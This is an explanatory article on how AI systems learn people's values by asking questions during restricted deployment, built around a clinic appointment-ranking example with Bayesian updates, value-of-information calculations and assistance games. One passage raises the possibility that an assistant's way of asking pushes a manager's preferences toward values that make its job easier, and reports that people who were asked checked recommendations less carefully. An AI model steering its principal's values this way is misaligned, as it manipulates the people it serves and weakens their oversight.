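# How AI systems learn people's values by asking during restricted deployment

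## What does it mean for an AI system to learn values by asking?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people prefer by asking them questions or offering them choices. It matters for any AI system that decides or recommends on someone's behalf, because two people in identical circumstances can want different things. The system uses the answers to build a value model, an estimate of what a person or group values, and chooses or ranks actions based on that model. A query is a single question or choice presented to a person to update the estimate.

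One natural place to ask is a restricted deployment, meaning real use within limits on the task, users, permitted actions or time, usually with a person reviewing what the system does. The limits reduce the harm from mistakes while the system's model of people's values is still poor. They also make asking easier. Boutilier (2002) pointed out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP is a formal model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation stays hidden) that a good decision rarely requires full knowledge of someone's preferences. People don't have to say how much they would like an outcome that cannot occur in the setting where the system is used.

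### The clinic example

Take an assistant that ranks routine appointment requests for a single clinic. Emergencies go elsewhere, the assistant cannot book or cancel anything, and a receptionist approves the order each morning. Every request has two scores from 0 to 10, one for urgency (u) and one for waiting time (t), and the assistant computes its value as

v = w*u + (1 − w)*t

where w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only urgency counts, and at w = 0 the clinic runs a plain queue. The assistant has both scores for every request. What it lacks is w, which no medical record contains, since w expresses how the clinic trades one patient's claim against another's.

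For many pairs of requests, not knowing w does no harm, because one request is both more urgent and has waited longer, so it comes first at any w. But suppose request A scores 8 on urgency and 3 on waiting, while request B scores 4 and 9. A's value is 3 + 5w and B's is 9 − 5w, so A comes first if w is above 0.6 and B comes first if w is below 0.6. An answer about which of these two should come first therefore gives the system information about w.

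Robotics researchers use the same weighted sum. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), for instance, scores a robot's behaviour by adding up weighted features and treats each answer from the user as an observation about the weights. Real problems tend to have more than two features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a kidney allocation study in which participants chose between patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, elderly dependents and weekly working hours.

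### How one answer changes the estimate

To learn from an answer, the system needs a response model, an assumed link between what a person values and the answer they give, error included. The standard one gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(v(A) − v(B))))

The number b measures how consistently a person picks the option they value more. At b = 0, they pick each option half the time, and as b grows, they come to pick the higher-valued one almost every time. With b = 1, someone who values A two points more than B picks A about 88% of the time. With b = 0.5, this drops to about 73%.

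The curve concentrates errors where the options are nearly equal, whereas Boutilier's own model used flat error rates, so that a wrong answer was equally likely however close the options were. The curve fits what Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) remarked in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, that answers are most reliable far from the point of indifference and least reliable near it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also derives the formula from a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. A lower standard of "good enough" gives a lower b.

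Now let the assistant begin with three candidate values for w, each with probability one third. (A working system would spread its probability over the whole range from 0 to 1, but three candidates keep the arithmetic visible.) It asks the clinic's manager whether A or B should come first, and she picks A. With b = 1 the update looks like this:

| Candidate w | Probability before | v(A) − v(B) | Chance of answering "A" | Probability after |
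|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | +2 | 0.881 | 0.754 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the chance of the observed answer if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) applies the same rule and curve, with b fixed at 1, to people's choices between two robot movements.

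The average estimate of w has moved from 0.50 to 0.72. Before the answer, the assistant would have placed B ahead of A by 6.5 to 5.5; afterwards A leads by 6.6 to 5.4. The manager has just told the assistant that A comes first, so the benefit of asking her lies in the pairs nobody asked about. For example, a request with urgency 6 and waiting time 4 used to score below one with urgency 3 and waiting time 9, by 5.0 to 6.0, and now scores above it, by 5.4 to 4.7.

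How far one answer moves the estimate depends on b. If the assistant had assumed b = 0.5, the average would have risen only to 0.65. An assistant that overestimates the manager's consistency will infer too much from a careless answer. If the chooser is assumed to be perfectly consistent, every answer becomes a hard constraint, as Jeon and colleagues note. In this example, the first answer would then have ruled out 0.2 and 0.5.

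Suppose that a week later the manager sees the same two requests and picks B. If we assume she is perfectly consistent, her two choices rule out every candidate value of w and the calculation breaks down. With b = 1, the probabilities become roughly 0.06, 0.62 and 0.33, and the average value of w is 0.58, close to the 0.6 at which A and B tie. Because the formula assumes w is fixed, her contradictory choices can only count as evidence that the two requests are nearly equal to her.

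### Asking, observing and fixed sets of ratings

The assistant could also infer w from last year's bookings, which researchers call learning from demonstrations. Many other kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence too. Jeon and colleagues include switching a robot off, and even a row of shoes that someone has lined up by a door. A demonstration can be more informative than an answer. In their example of a robot finding its way around a rug, one demonstrated path rules out more candidate values than one comparison between two paths.

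A system that learns by observation has to guess which options the person was choosing between, whereas a query states them. For example, a booking log shows that the receptionist gave B the Tuesday slot, but it may omit that A's patient could not come on Tuesday. An assistant that assumed the receptionist could have given the slot to either A or B would draw a false conclusion about w. The two methods combine well. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning from preferences, takes its starting probabilities from demonstrations collected beforehand and then refines them with queries.

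Learning from a fixed batch of human ratings is closer to asking. Someone draws up 200 pairs of requests in advance, the staff label all of them, and the system fits w to the results. The staff answer questions, but no answer affects which question comes next. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls such methods passive and contrasts them with interactive ones, whose queries can change with the user's responses.

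Active learning is interactive, meaning that the system uses the answers so far to choose its next query. This can reduce the number of answers the system needs. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. The program was right 73% of the time after 30 labels on randomly chosen posts, and 81% of the time after 30 labels on the posts it was least sure about. The drawback, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) explains, is that the queries have to come one after another, because each one uses all the earlier answers.

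I would not carry those percentages over to the clinic. We can check whether a post is about baseball, but we have no true value of w to compare with the assistant's estimate. The early answers, which shape the later questions, may also be unsettled. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, when an artificial respondent's preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features to weigh.

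### The cycle in a restricted deployment

On Monday morning the assistant ranks forty requests and the receptionist approves the list, perhaps after moving one or two. Most pairs of requests come out in the same order under every plausible value of w. But for a few pairs near the cut-off for this week's slots, the order depends on w, and so does who has to wait. The assistant can ask the manager about one of these pairs. It should ask if the value of information, meaning the improvement her answer is likely to make to the ranking, outweighs the bother of asking. After she answers, the assistant updates its estimate of w, ranks the list again, and starts Tuesday with the new estimate.

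Chajewska and colleagues described the core of this loop in 2000. Their program used its current estimate of a person's preferences to compute the best course of action. If the expected loss from stopping was below a set threshold, it stopped. Otherwise, it asked another question and updated its estimate with the reply. Its starting probabilities could come from a database of other people's preferences, much as a new clinic's assistant might start from the weights of nearby clinics.

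That program ended with a recommendation to one patient. A restricted deployment continues, and eventually someone has to decide whether to expand it to a second clinic, to other kinds of request, or to booking without the receptionist's approval. That decision is for people to make, and a narrow range for w settles only part of it. Hundreds of answers about routine requests could give a precise estimate of w for those requests without showing how the same clinic would rank a child against an adult.

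### From decision analysis to language-model assistants

Decision analysts used questions to measure people's values before computers did. They help people make hard choices by putting numbers on odds and outcomes, and they took one method, the standard gamble, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. The analyst describes a chronic illness and a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills painlessly, then varies the probability until the patient changes their answer about whether to take the pill. The probability at which the answer changes is the value the patient places on living with the illness, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best).

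The method is slow and unpleasant, and a real decision may need dozens of such numbers. The prenatal-testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied had more than 70 possible outcomes. Clinicians often gave up and used one set of values for everybody, which produced rules such as recommending the test to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues instead assigned probabilities to each patient's possible values, so that a program could pick the few questions that mattered for her. Boutilier then showed that picking the best single question each time can fail, because a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing when no single answer would change the decision, even if two answers together would.

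Recommender systems faced the same problem with new users, about whom they had no data. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) proposes asking a new user to rate a product when the expected improvement in recommendations outweighs the delay and mental effort of rating it.

In robotics, the unknown became a reward function, the score that a robot tries to maximise, and the queries became pairs of movements. Some later systems, including one that Paul Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, replaced the handful of weights with a neural network. Jeon and colleagues note that this line of work computes only the best-fitting reward, not a full set of probabilities. This makes large problems feasible to solve, but it leaves out the measure of uncertainty that the clinic's assistant needs to decide when to ask. Over the same years, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the assistance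 game, a formal model in which a person and a system share one goal that only the person knows.

Language models removed the need to write the questions beforehand. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes, using questions it wrote itself, and then predict their judgements on new cases. More recently, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with the older decision theory. Its assistant keeps a short list of written guesses about what the user wants, each with a weight, and asks a question only when the expected benefit of asking exceeds that of acting immediately.

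How often ordinary assistants ask is less clear. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls asking scarce in practice, while *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly common. Both could be right if asking is still rare but becoming more common.

### A query is also an event

Boutilier's model, like most later work, assumes that a query reveals something about the user's preferences without changing them. But answering may change the user's preferences or behavior. If the clinic's manager had never weighed a painful knee against a nine-week wait until the assistant asked her to, her answer could be a constructed preference, one she formed while answering. She may then give urgency more weight in the rest of her work. Or her preferences may stay the same, but she may check the list less carefully because the assistant has consulted her.

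Some evidence supports the last of these. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people an assistant's recommendations, some with a planted mistake. People who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among those who had answered none. The recommendations were also tailored to people's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a tailored reply. Li and colleagues saw no shift in preferences themselves when they compared the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a prompt.

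That result is somewhat reassuring, but their topics included news articles and the format of email addresses, where most people have little at stake. Keswani and colleagues warn that the assumption of stable preferences is doubtful for moral judgements, which concern harm to others. The clinic's w is a moral judgement because the patients are the ones who wait.

The manager's two contradictory answers may mean that A and B are nearly equal to her and she wavered. Or the first question may have set her thinking and she now wants something different, which the formula cannot express. In the first case the assistant should pool the two answers, and in the second it should give more weight to the later one or find out what changed her mind. If its own question did, then asking changes w as well as measuring it, and some ways of asking will push w towards values that make the assistant's job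 easier.

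## When is a question worth asking?

To calculate the value of information, the assistant compares the result it expects if it acts on its present estimate with the result it expects if it hears an answer first. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on decision theory. The rule is to ask when

(expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) > cost of asking

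The first term is an average because the assistant has to choose whether to ask before it knows the answer. For each possible answer, it finds the best action and weights that action's value by how likely the answer is.

### One slot and two requests

Suppose two requests could fill Thursday's last slot. One is more urgent and the other has waited longer. To simplify the arithmetic, we consider only two possibilities instead of the full range of weights w: the manager puts urgency first, or she puts waiting time first. The assistant assigns a 60% probability to urgency first. A correct ordering is worth 10 and a wrong one 0.

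If the assistant acts now, its best option is to put the urgent request first, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for the opposite order.

With a perfect answer, the assistant always gets the order right, which is worth 10, a gain of 4. No question about this slot can be worth more than that gain, so if the burden of asking exceeds 4, the assistant doesn't need to consider what to ask.

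If the manager's answer is right only 80% of the time, she says "urgency" correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and by mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, for a total of 0.56. When she says it, the urgent request should come first in 0.48/0.56, or 86%, of cases, so following her answer is worth 8.6. She says "waiting time" with probability 0.44 and is correct in 73% of those cases, so following that answer is worth 7.3. The average, 0.56 × 8.6 + 0.44 × 7.3, comes to 8, and the gain from asking is 2.

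| Reliability of the answer | If she says "urgency", chance that this is right | If she says "waiting time", chance that this is right | Expected value after asking | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 86% | 73% | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, a 60% reliable answer changes the assistant's confidence in "urgency first" but not what it does. Its confidence rises to 69% or falls to 50%, depending on what she says. At 69% it keeps the urgent request on top, and at 50% both orders are worth 5, so it has no reason to switch. Asking therefore leaves it with the same 6 it had already.

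If there are two options with equal stakes, the manager is right with probability r, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, then asking gains 10 × (r − p) when r is larger than p and nothing otherwise. An assistant that is already 90% sure therefore gains nothing from an answer that is right 80% of the time.

Answers that are only 60% reliable can still be useful in combination. Suppose the assistant asks two members of staff who err independently. If both say "waiting time", the probability of "waiting time first" rises from 40% to 60%, and the assistant switches. Averaged over all their possible answers, the two replies raise the expected value from 6 to 6.48, although either one alone would add nothing. A program that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain, which is the weakness Boutilier found in such programs.

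The example also varies the manager's reliability while holding the stakes at 10. Under the standard response model, though, she is least reliable when the options are nearly equal in value, so a mistake matters little.

### What asking costs

If the burden of asking is 1 on the same scale, the assistant should ask only when the manager is more than 70% reliable. Setting the scale is hard because someone has to decide how many minutes of a manager's time equal one correctly ordered pair of patients. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a fixed penalty per question and describe the accurate modelling of mental effort as an open research problem. A fixed penalty probably understates the burden of the tenth question of the day. It also leaves out any tendency for managers to check the assistant's work less carefully after being consulted.

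The benefit of asking is also easy to underestimate, because the manager's answer about Thursday's slot is evidence about w, which also determines the right choice for other slots. If twenty slots this month depend on the same uncertainty, an 80% reliable answer that settles how to treat them all is worth 40, and the assistant only has to ask once. Other things being equal, early questions in a deployment should therefore be worth more than late ones, and an assistant that values each question only by its effect on the current decision will ask too few.

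### Asking in advance or when it matters

The simplest way to build such an assistant is to separate learning from acting. The clinic's staff label a fixed batch of pairs during a setup week, and the assistant then ranks requests without asking. But someone has to choose the questions before anybody knows which ones will matter. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, observe that people often specify rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are most uncertain about what would help the system.

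The rule can account for the value of waiting to ask. Suppose the assistant is unsure how to treat requests from patients who have already missed an appointment, and there is a 20% chance that such a request will compete for a slot this month. An answer would gain 2 if that happens, and asking always loses 1. Asking during setup is worth 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, while asking only if the case arises is worth 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2. The question is therefore worth asking only once the case arises, provided the manager can answer before the list goes out.

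A system that postpones questions in this way needs a single policy for both asking and acting. Assistance games formalize this. The person and the assistant share a goal that only the person knows, and the assistant chooses each action based on what both have done so far. Asking is one of its possible actions, and its only value comes from the better actions it makes possible later. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the framework under another name in 2014, two years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did.

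Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They showed that if the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy amounts to solving a POMDP, the same kind of problem that Boutilier had used for preference elicitation. The game also allows the person to adapt to the assistant, for instance by choosing actions that teach it. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), neural networks that Woodward and colleagues trained in an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions without a separate reward for questions.

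Ordinary chatbot training does not encourage models to ask questions. Developers fine-tune language models on human ratings of single replies, and a rater comparing two replies may well prefer an answer to a clarifying question. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages clarifying questions, because the ratings don't include the benefit of the better reply that would have followed a turn later.

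### Training an assistant inside the game

For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except in toy cases, and earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to the building game Minecraft, where a person builds one of more than 10^400 possible houses from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either one does so incorrectly.

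An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to place almost no blocks because most of its early ones were wrong. Even after tuning, it built only about 7% of the house. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a planner adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. In a trial with real people, participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

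This assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it cannot ask questions in words. When it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others, so it learned from the correction what it could not ask. Relying on corrections is reasonable in Minecraft, where a wrong block loses one point and takes seconds to undo. In the clinic, a patient can lose another week to a wrong guess, so the same rule would favour asking.

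Watching a person can also fail to show a robot what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. For the first shape, the person's only good move is to add a block at the side. For the second, adding a block at the side or on top is equally good. A robot that assumes the person is just trying to build their shape will treat a side block as twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. A side block raises that to 40%, so the robot still completes the second shape. A block on top would make the robot more confident in the second shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, the person has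 no move that stops it from building the wrong one.

Asking the person directly would end the confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person chooses moves to inform it. The robot takes the side block as a sign of the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by building upwards. Similarly, if the clinic's receptionist would approve Monday's list under either weighting, the system learns nothing about w from her approval, even if she gives it every Monday.

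Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model in an assistance game. Messages would count as actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. The researchers have not built such an assistant, but they expect it would ask clarifying questions when tasks are too complex to describe in a message or two.

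Much would depend on the simulated user. In the Minecraft work, simulated builders that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a version that combined planning with imitation of recordings from five people. A network trained with a simulated user picks up habits of asking that worked with that user, without having to calculate the value of information. Those habits may not suit a manager who answers tersely or changes her mind.

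### What the theory guarantees

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person knows what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. In the clinic, the manager might put a mark on one request each morning, and the assistant would have to learn from the results what her marks mean.

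The proof compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. The two are guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's reward, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, a hundred times as many rounds reduces this average to about a third. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy through a string of actions, the average falls to a tenth. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 63%, unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false.

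Two of the guarantee's assumptions matter for a real deployment. First, the person, like the assistant, must follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which no clinic manager is going to do. Second, her preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. So the guarantee does not cover a manager whose priorities shift because of what the assistant asked her last week.

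### Calculating the value with a language model

A system can also apply the rule directly, with no special training. The method of Dong and colleagues does this while a language model is running. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible replies, restricted to yes or no or a short list of options, and estimates the probabilities again given each reply. The program then calculates the value of the best action after each reply, averages these values, and subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

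The usual alternative is to have the system ask until it reaches a confidence threshold, such as 90%, but this ignores the stakes. An assistant that is 60% sure how to order two patients and 60% sure which font the manager prefers for the printed list would ask about both. If a correct font is worth 0.1, even a perfect answer to the font question gains only 0.04.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnoses from real doctor-patient conversations, worth 10 each. They also tested it on flight recommendations and an online shop, where they removed details from customers' requests. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In one version of the guessing game, where each question reduced the score by 0.05, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65.

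In the same comparison, the method scored 1.38 when a question cost 0.10, while a tuned confidence threshold scored 2.28. At a cost of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while a system that never asked scored 0. Because the method asks only when it expects a gain after costs, it should not do worse than never asking if its probabilities are accurate, except by chance. The model most likely overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. They also fixed the sets of questions and actions in advance, so the results provide little evidence about a system that has to think up its own.

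The method also calculates the value of only the next question. For the clinic's two members of staff, who are each 60% reliable, it would find no gain in asking the first and so would never ask the second.

### Guessing from what other people want

Guessing from other people's preferences is often the easiest alternative to asking. Many preferences go together, so one answer can reveal several others, and if a pattern is common enough, the system may not need even that answer. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this with users who each have n yes-or-no preferences and belong to one of two groups. The groups have opposite default preferences on every item, and each user differs from their group's default on each item with probability p. The system asks about k items and guesses the rest. A user's utility is n minus k minus the number of wrong guesses.

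When the groups are equally large and users rarely depart from the pattern, a single question is worth asking because the answer nearly identifies the user's group. If departures are common, the best policy is to ask nothing, since the answer is little help in guessing the other items. When one group is much larger, asking nothing can be best however often users depart from the pattern, at least when there are few items to guess.

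An example shows why the last result is uncomfortable. Suppose clinics differ on ten scheduling choices, 90% of them follow an urgency-led pattern and 10% a queue-led one, and p is 5%. An assistant that asks nothing and assumes the urgency-led pattern gives an urgency-led clinic a utility of 9.5 and a queue-led clinic 0.5, for an average of 8.6. If it asks one question and guesses the pattern from the reply, every clinic gets about 8.1. Not asking gives a higher average by less than half a point, but it gets nearly every choice wrong for one clinic in ten.

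Park and colleagues therefore add a term for aversion to inequality, which gives more weight to users who fare badly. They tested it on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, treating each person's two favourites out of ten kinds as likes and the rest as dislikes, with a penalty of 0.3 per question. The best number of questions was four with no aversion to inequality, nine with moderate aversion and all ten with strong aversion. The benefits of asking outweighed the penalty only from the third question, so here too a system that looked one question ahead could have asked none.

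More concern for the worst-off does not always mean more questions. In the theoretical model, where the burden of a question equals the benefit of a correct guess, the best number of questions rises at first as this concern grows and can then fall back to zero. Park and colleagues also assume that the system has the exact distribution of preferences and that questions burden everyone equally. The first assumption favors guessing. A new clinic's assistant that borrows its starting weights from nearby clinics may not have the information to tell that its own clinic is the unusual one, and under the average-utility rule it would not be worthwhile to find out.

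### Do agents ask when they should?

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web-searching language-model agents ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. The researchers planted 463 ambiguities in these questions, for example by rewording a clue so that it fits several films or people. At each step the agent can search, answer or ask a simulated user, who then supplies the missing clue.

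The best of eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when given no hint that requests might be ambiguous. Removing the ambiguities raised scores by 27 to 40 percentage points for the five models tested both ways. Every original question contained at least one ambiguity, but the models asked for clarification at most 0.84 times per question on average.

Agents did better when they asked the user. Those that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed almost immediately and 51.9% for those that kept searching before guessing. Tao and colleagues suggest that the persistent searchers had often found several candidates and still didn't ask the user. All three figures come from the same set of steps, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Each agent chose its own approach, and agents may have searched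 longest on the steps they found hardest. The designers also made sure that a single clue would resolve each ambiguity, so 93% is close to the success rate with perfect answers, and we can infer little from it about vague or mistaken ones.

Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity helped them notice it more than it helped them answer correctly. The average score on a combined measure of how many ambiguities an agent catches and how often its questions are warranted rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often with the hint but got slightly fewer final answers right. Qwen3.6-Max had trouble deciding when to ask. Without the hint, it sought clarification on only about one in fourteen of the questions it was given, though nearly 95% of its clarifying questions were to the point.

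These are ambiguities of fact, which the right clue can settle, and Tao and colleagues leave subjective preferences to later work. One of their results is still close to the clinic's problem. Agents noticed false statements in a request more easily than missing criteria, such as the standard to use for a ranking, probably because the search results contradicted the false statements. The clinic's w is a missing criterion. Nothing in the appointment records will contradict a wrong value of w, so an agent that asks only when the evidence conflicts would rank the requests every morning without asking about it.

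## Which question should the system ask next?

Suppose the assistant has decided that a question about w is worth the manager's time. Forty requests make 780 pairs, but she will answer one or two questions before the list goes out. The usual approach is to score every pair, ask about the highest-scoring one, and rescore the pairs after she answers.

### From uncertainty to information

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest rule. The assistant predicts the manager's answer for each pair and asks about the pair where its prediction is closest to 50/50. The newsgroup program in Settles's survey chose posts this way.

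Volume removal chooses the question expected to rule out the most candidate value models. Let w again be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability, and compare request C (u = 7, t = 4) with request D (u = 3, t = 6). C's value is 4 + 3w and D's is 6 − 3w, so D ranks first at w = 0.2 and C ranks first at 0.5 and 0.8. If the manager never erred, the answer "C" would rule out one candidate and "D" would rule out two, so the question would rule out 4/9 of the candidates on average. If she can err, each candidate loses more weight the less probable her answer was under it, but none is ruled out completely. The system then asks the question expected to remove the most total weight.

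Both rules fail when two requests are identical. The manager can only choose at random, whatever w is, so the prediction is exactly 50/50 and the pair gets the top score under uncertainty sampling. Under volume removal, every candidate loses half its weight, which is the most a two-way question can remove on average, but rescaling then returns each candidate to one third. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a set of identical options always maximises the volume-removal score. The paper notes that the rule works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at a different one.

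Information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew w:

information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is already certain has 0. H(answer) is the assistant's uncertainty about what the manager will say. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew w, and E_w averages that over the candidates.

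For identical requests, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For C against D, suppose the manager picks the request she values more 90% of the time. She then picks C with probability 0.1 if w is 0.2 and 0.9 if w is 0.5 or 0.8, which averages 0.63. A 63/37 split has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Once w is known, the split is 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.48 bits.

Measuring the uncertainty about w directly gives the same number. With three equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 1.585 bits. The answer "C" leaves 1.245 bits and "D" leaves 0.866, for a weighted average of 1.106, which is 0.48 lower. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, preferred to work with the answers because this takes much less computation. Working with w directly requires a separate update for every possible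 answer to every question under consideration, whereas the formula needs only the current probabilities. They named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, since the best questions are those for which the candidates predict confident but conflicting answers. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) traces the underlying strategy to Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design.

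The table compares four pairs. A and B are the requests the manager has already judged, but the scores use the original equal probabilities. The last column uses the response curve at b = 1 instead of the fixed 90% reliability.

| Pair (u, t) | Chance of the less likely answer | Expected weight removed | Information gain, 90% reliable | Information gain, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
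| C (7, 4) against D (3, 6) | 37% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| A (8, 3) against B (4, 9) | 37% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| (7, 6) against (4, 3) | 10% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager answers every question equally reliably, asking her to compare C with D is as useful as asking her to compare A with B. If her reliability follows the curve, it is only half as useful. Comparing C with D can only separate w = 0.2 from the other two values, and a manager with w = 0.2 values D just 0.8 points above C, so she would often give the wrong answer. The best question therefore depends on the response model as well as on what the assistant believes about w.

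### Optimal design and its limits

Optimal experimental design is a statistical approach to estimating unknown quantities as precisely as possible from a limited number of measurements. Zhao and Jun (2026) describe two common versions in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie, while G-optimal design shrinks the largest remaining uncertainty about any single pair.

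The clinic has only one weight, w, so D-optimal design picks the pair whose answer adds the most precision to the estimate of w. On the response curve with b = 1, an answer adds p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of one of the answers and s is the rate at which the difference in value changes with w. At w = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.20 for both A against B and C against D. But s is 10 for A against B and 6 for C against D, so the first pair adds about 20 and the second about 7. A pair of identical requests adds nothing because s = 0.

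Zhao and Jun object that both designs consider how wide the uncertainty is but ignore whether it affects the order. Suppose the assistant thinks one request beats another by somewhere between 2 and 6 points. Despite the wide range, it knows which request ranks higher. For a second pair, the range is only −0.2 to 0.5, but either request could rank higher. Their greedy rule scores each pair by half the width of its range minus the distance of the midpoint from zero. The first pair scores −2 and the second scores 0.2, so the system asks about the second.

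The greedy rule can need far fewer answers than a G-optimal method. For example, suppose there are ten pairs, each depending on its own weight, where nine have a difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs on the order of 1,000 answers to settle them all, while the greedy rule needs about 110.

Zhao and Jun also give a more complicated algorithm and prove that the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. By their formula, that factor is about 3 if nobody's preference between two options is stronger than 95%, and about 19 if preferences can reach 99.3%. The proof assumes that a true set of weights exists, that answers follow the response curve and that no pair is an exact tie. The algorithm must also ask people all the questions from its main rounds again at the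 end, because the proof requires the final estimate to use new answers that didn't influence which questions were chosen. A clinic manager would remember her first answers, so her second set would not be independent evidence.

In tests on a public dataset of human judgements about chatbot replies, the greedy rule predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. On artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It used its questions on the hard pairs, which all gave information about the same direction in the weights, so it learned little about the other directions.

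The case for concentrating on near ties depends on what counts as success. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order and treat all mistakes as equal. A rule that weighted mistakes by the harm they do would often not ask about the near tie, because a mistake there does the clinic little harm.

Information gain ignores the stakes too. Houlsby and colleagues present this as an advantage when the designer doesn't know which decisions the model will serve, or when the expected loss from those decisions is too hard to compute. But *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that uncertainty about a model's parameters can differ from uncertainty about the predictions people need. Suppose the only candidates left for w are 0.5 and 0.8, and every contested pair this month ties at a value below 0.4. An answer about A and B would still give information about w, but it wouldn't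 change the list.

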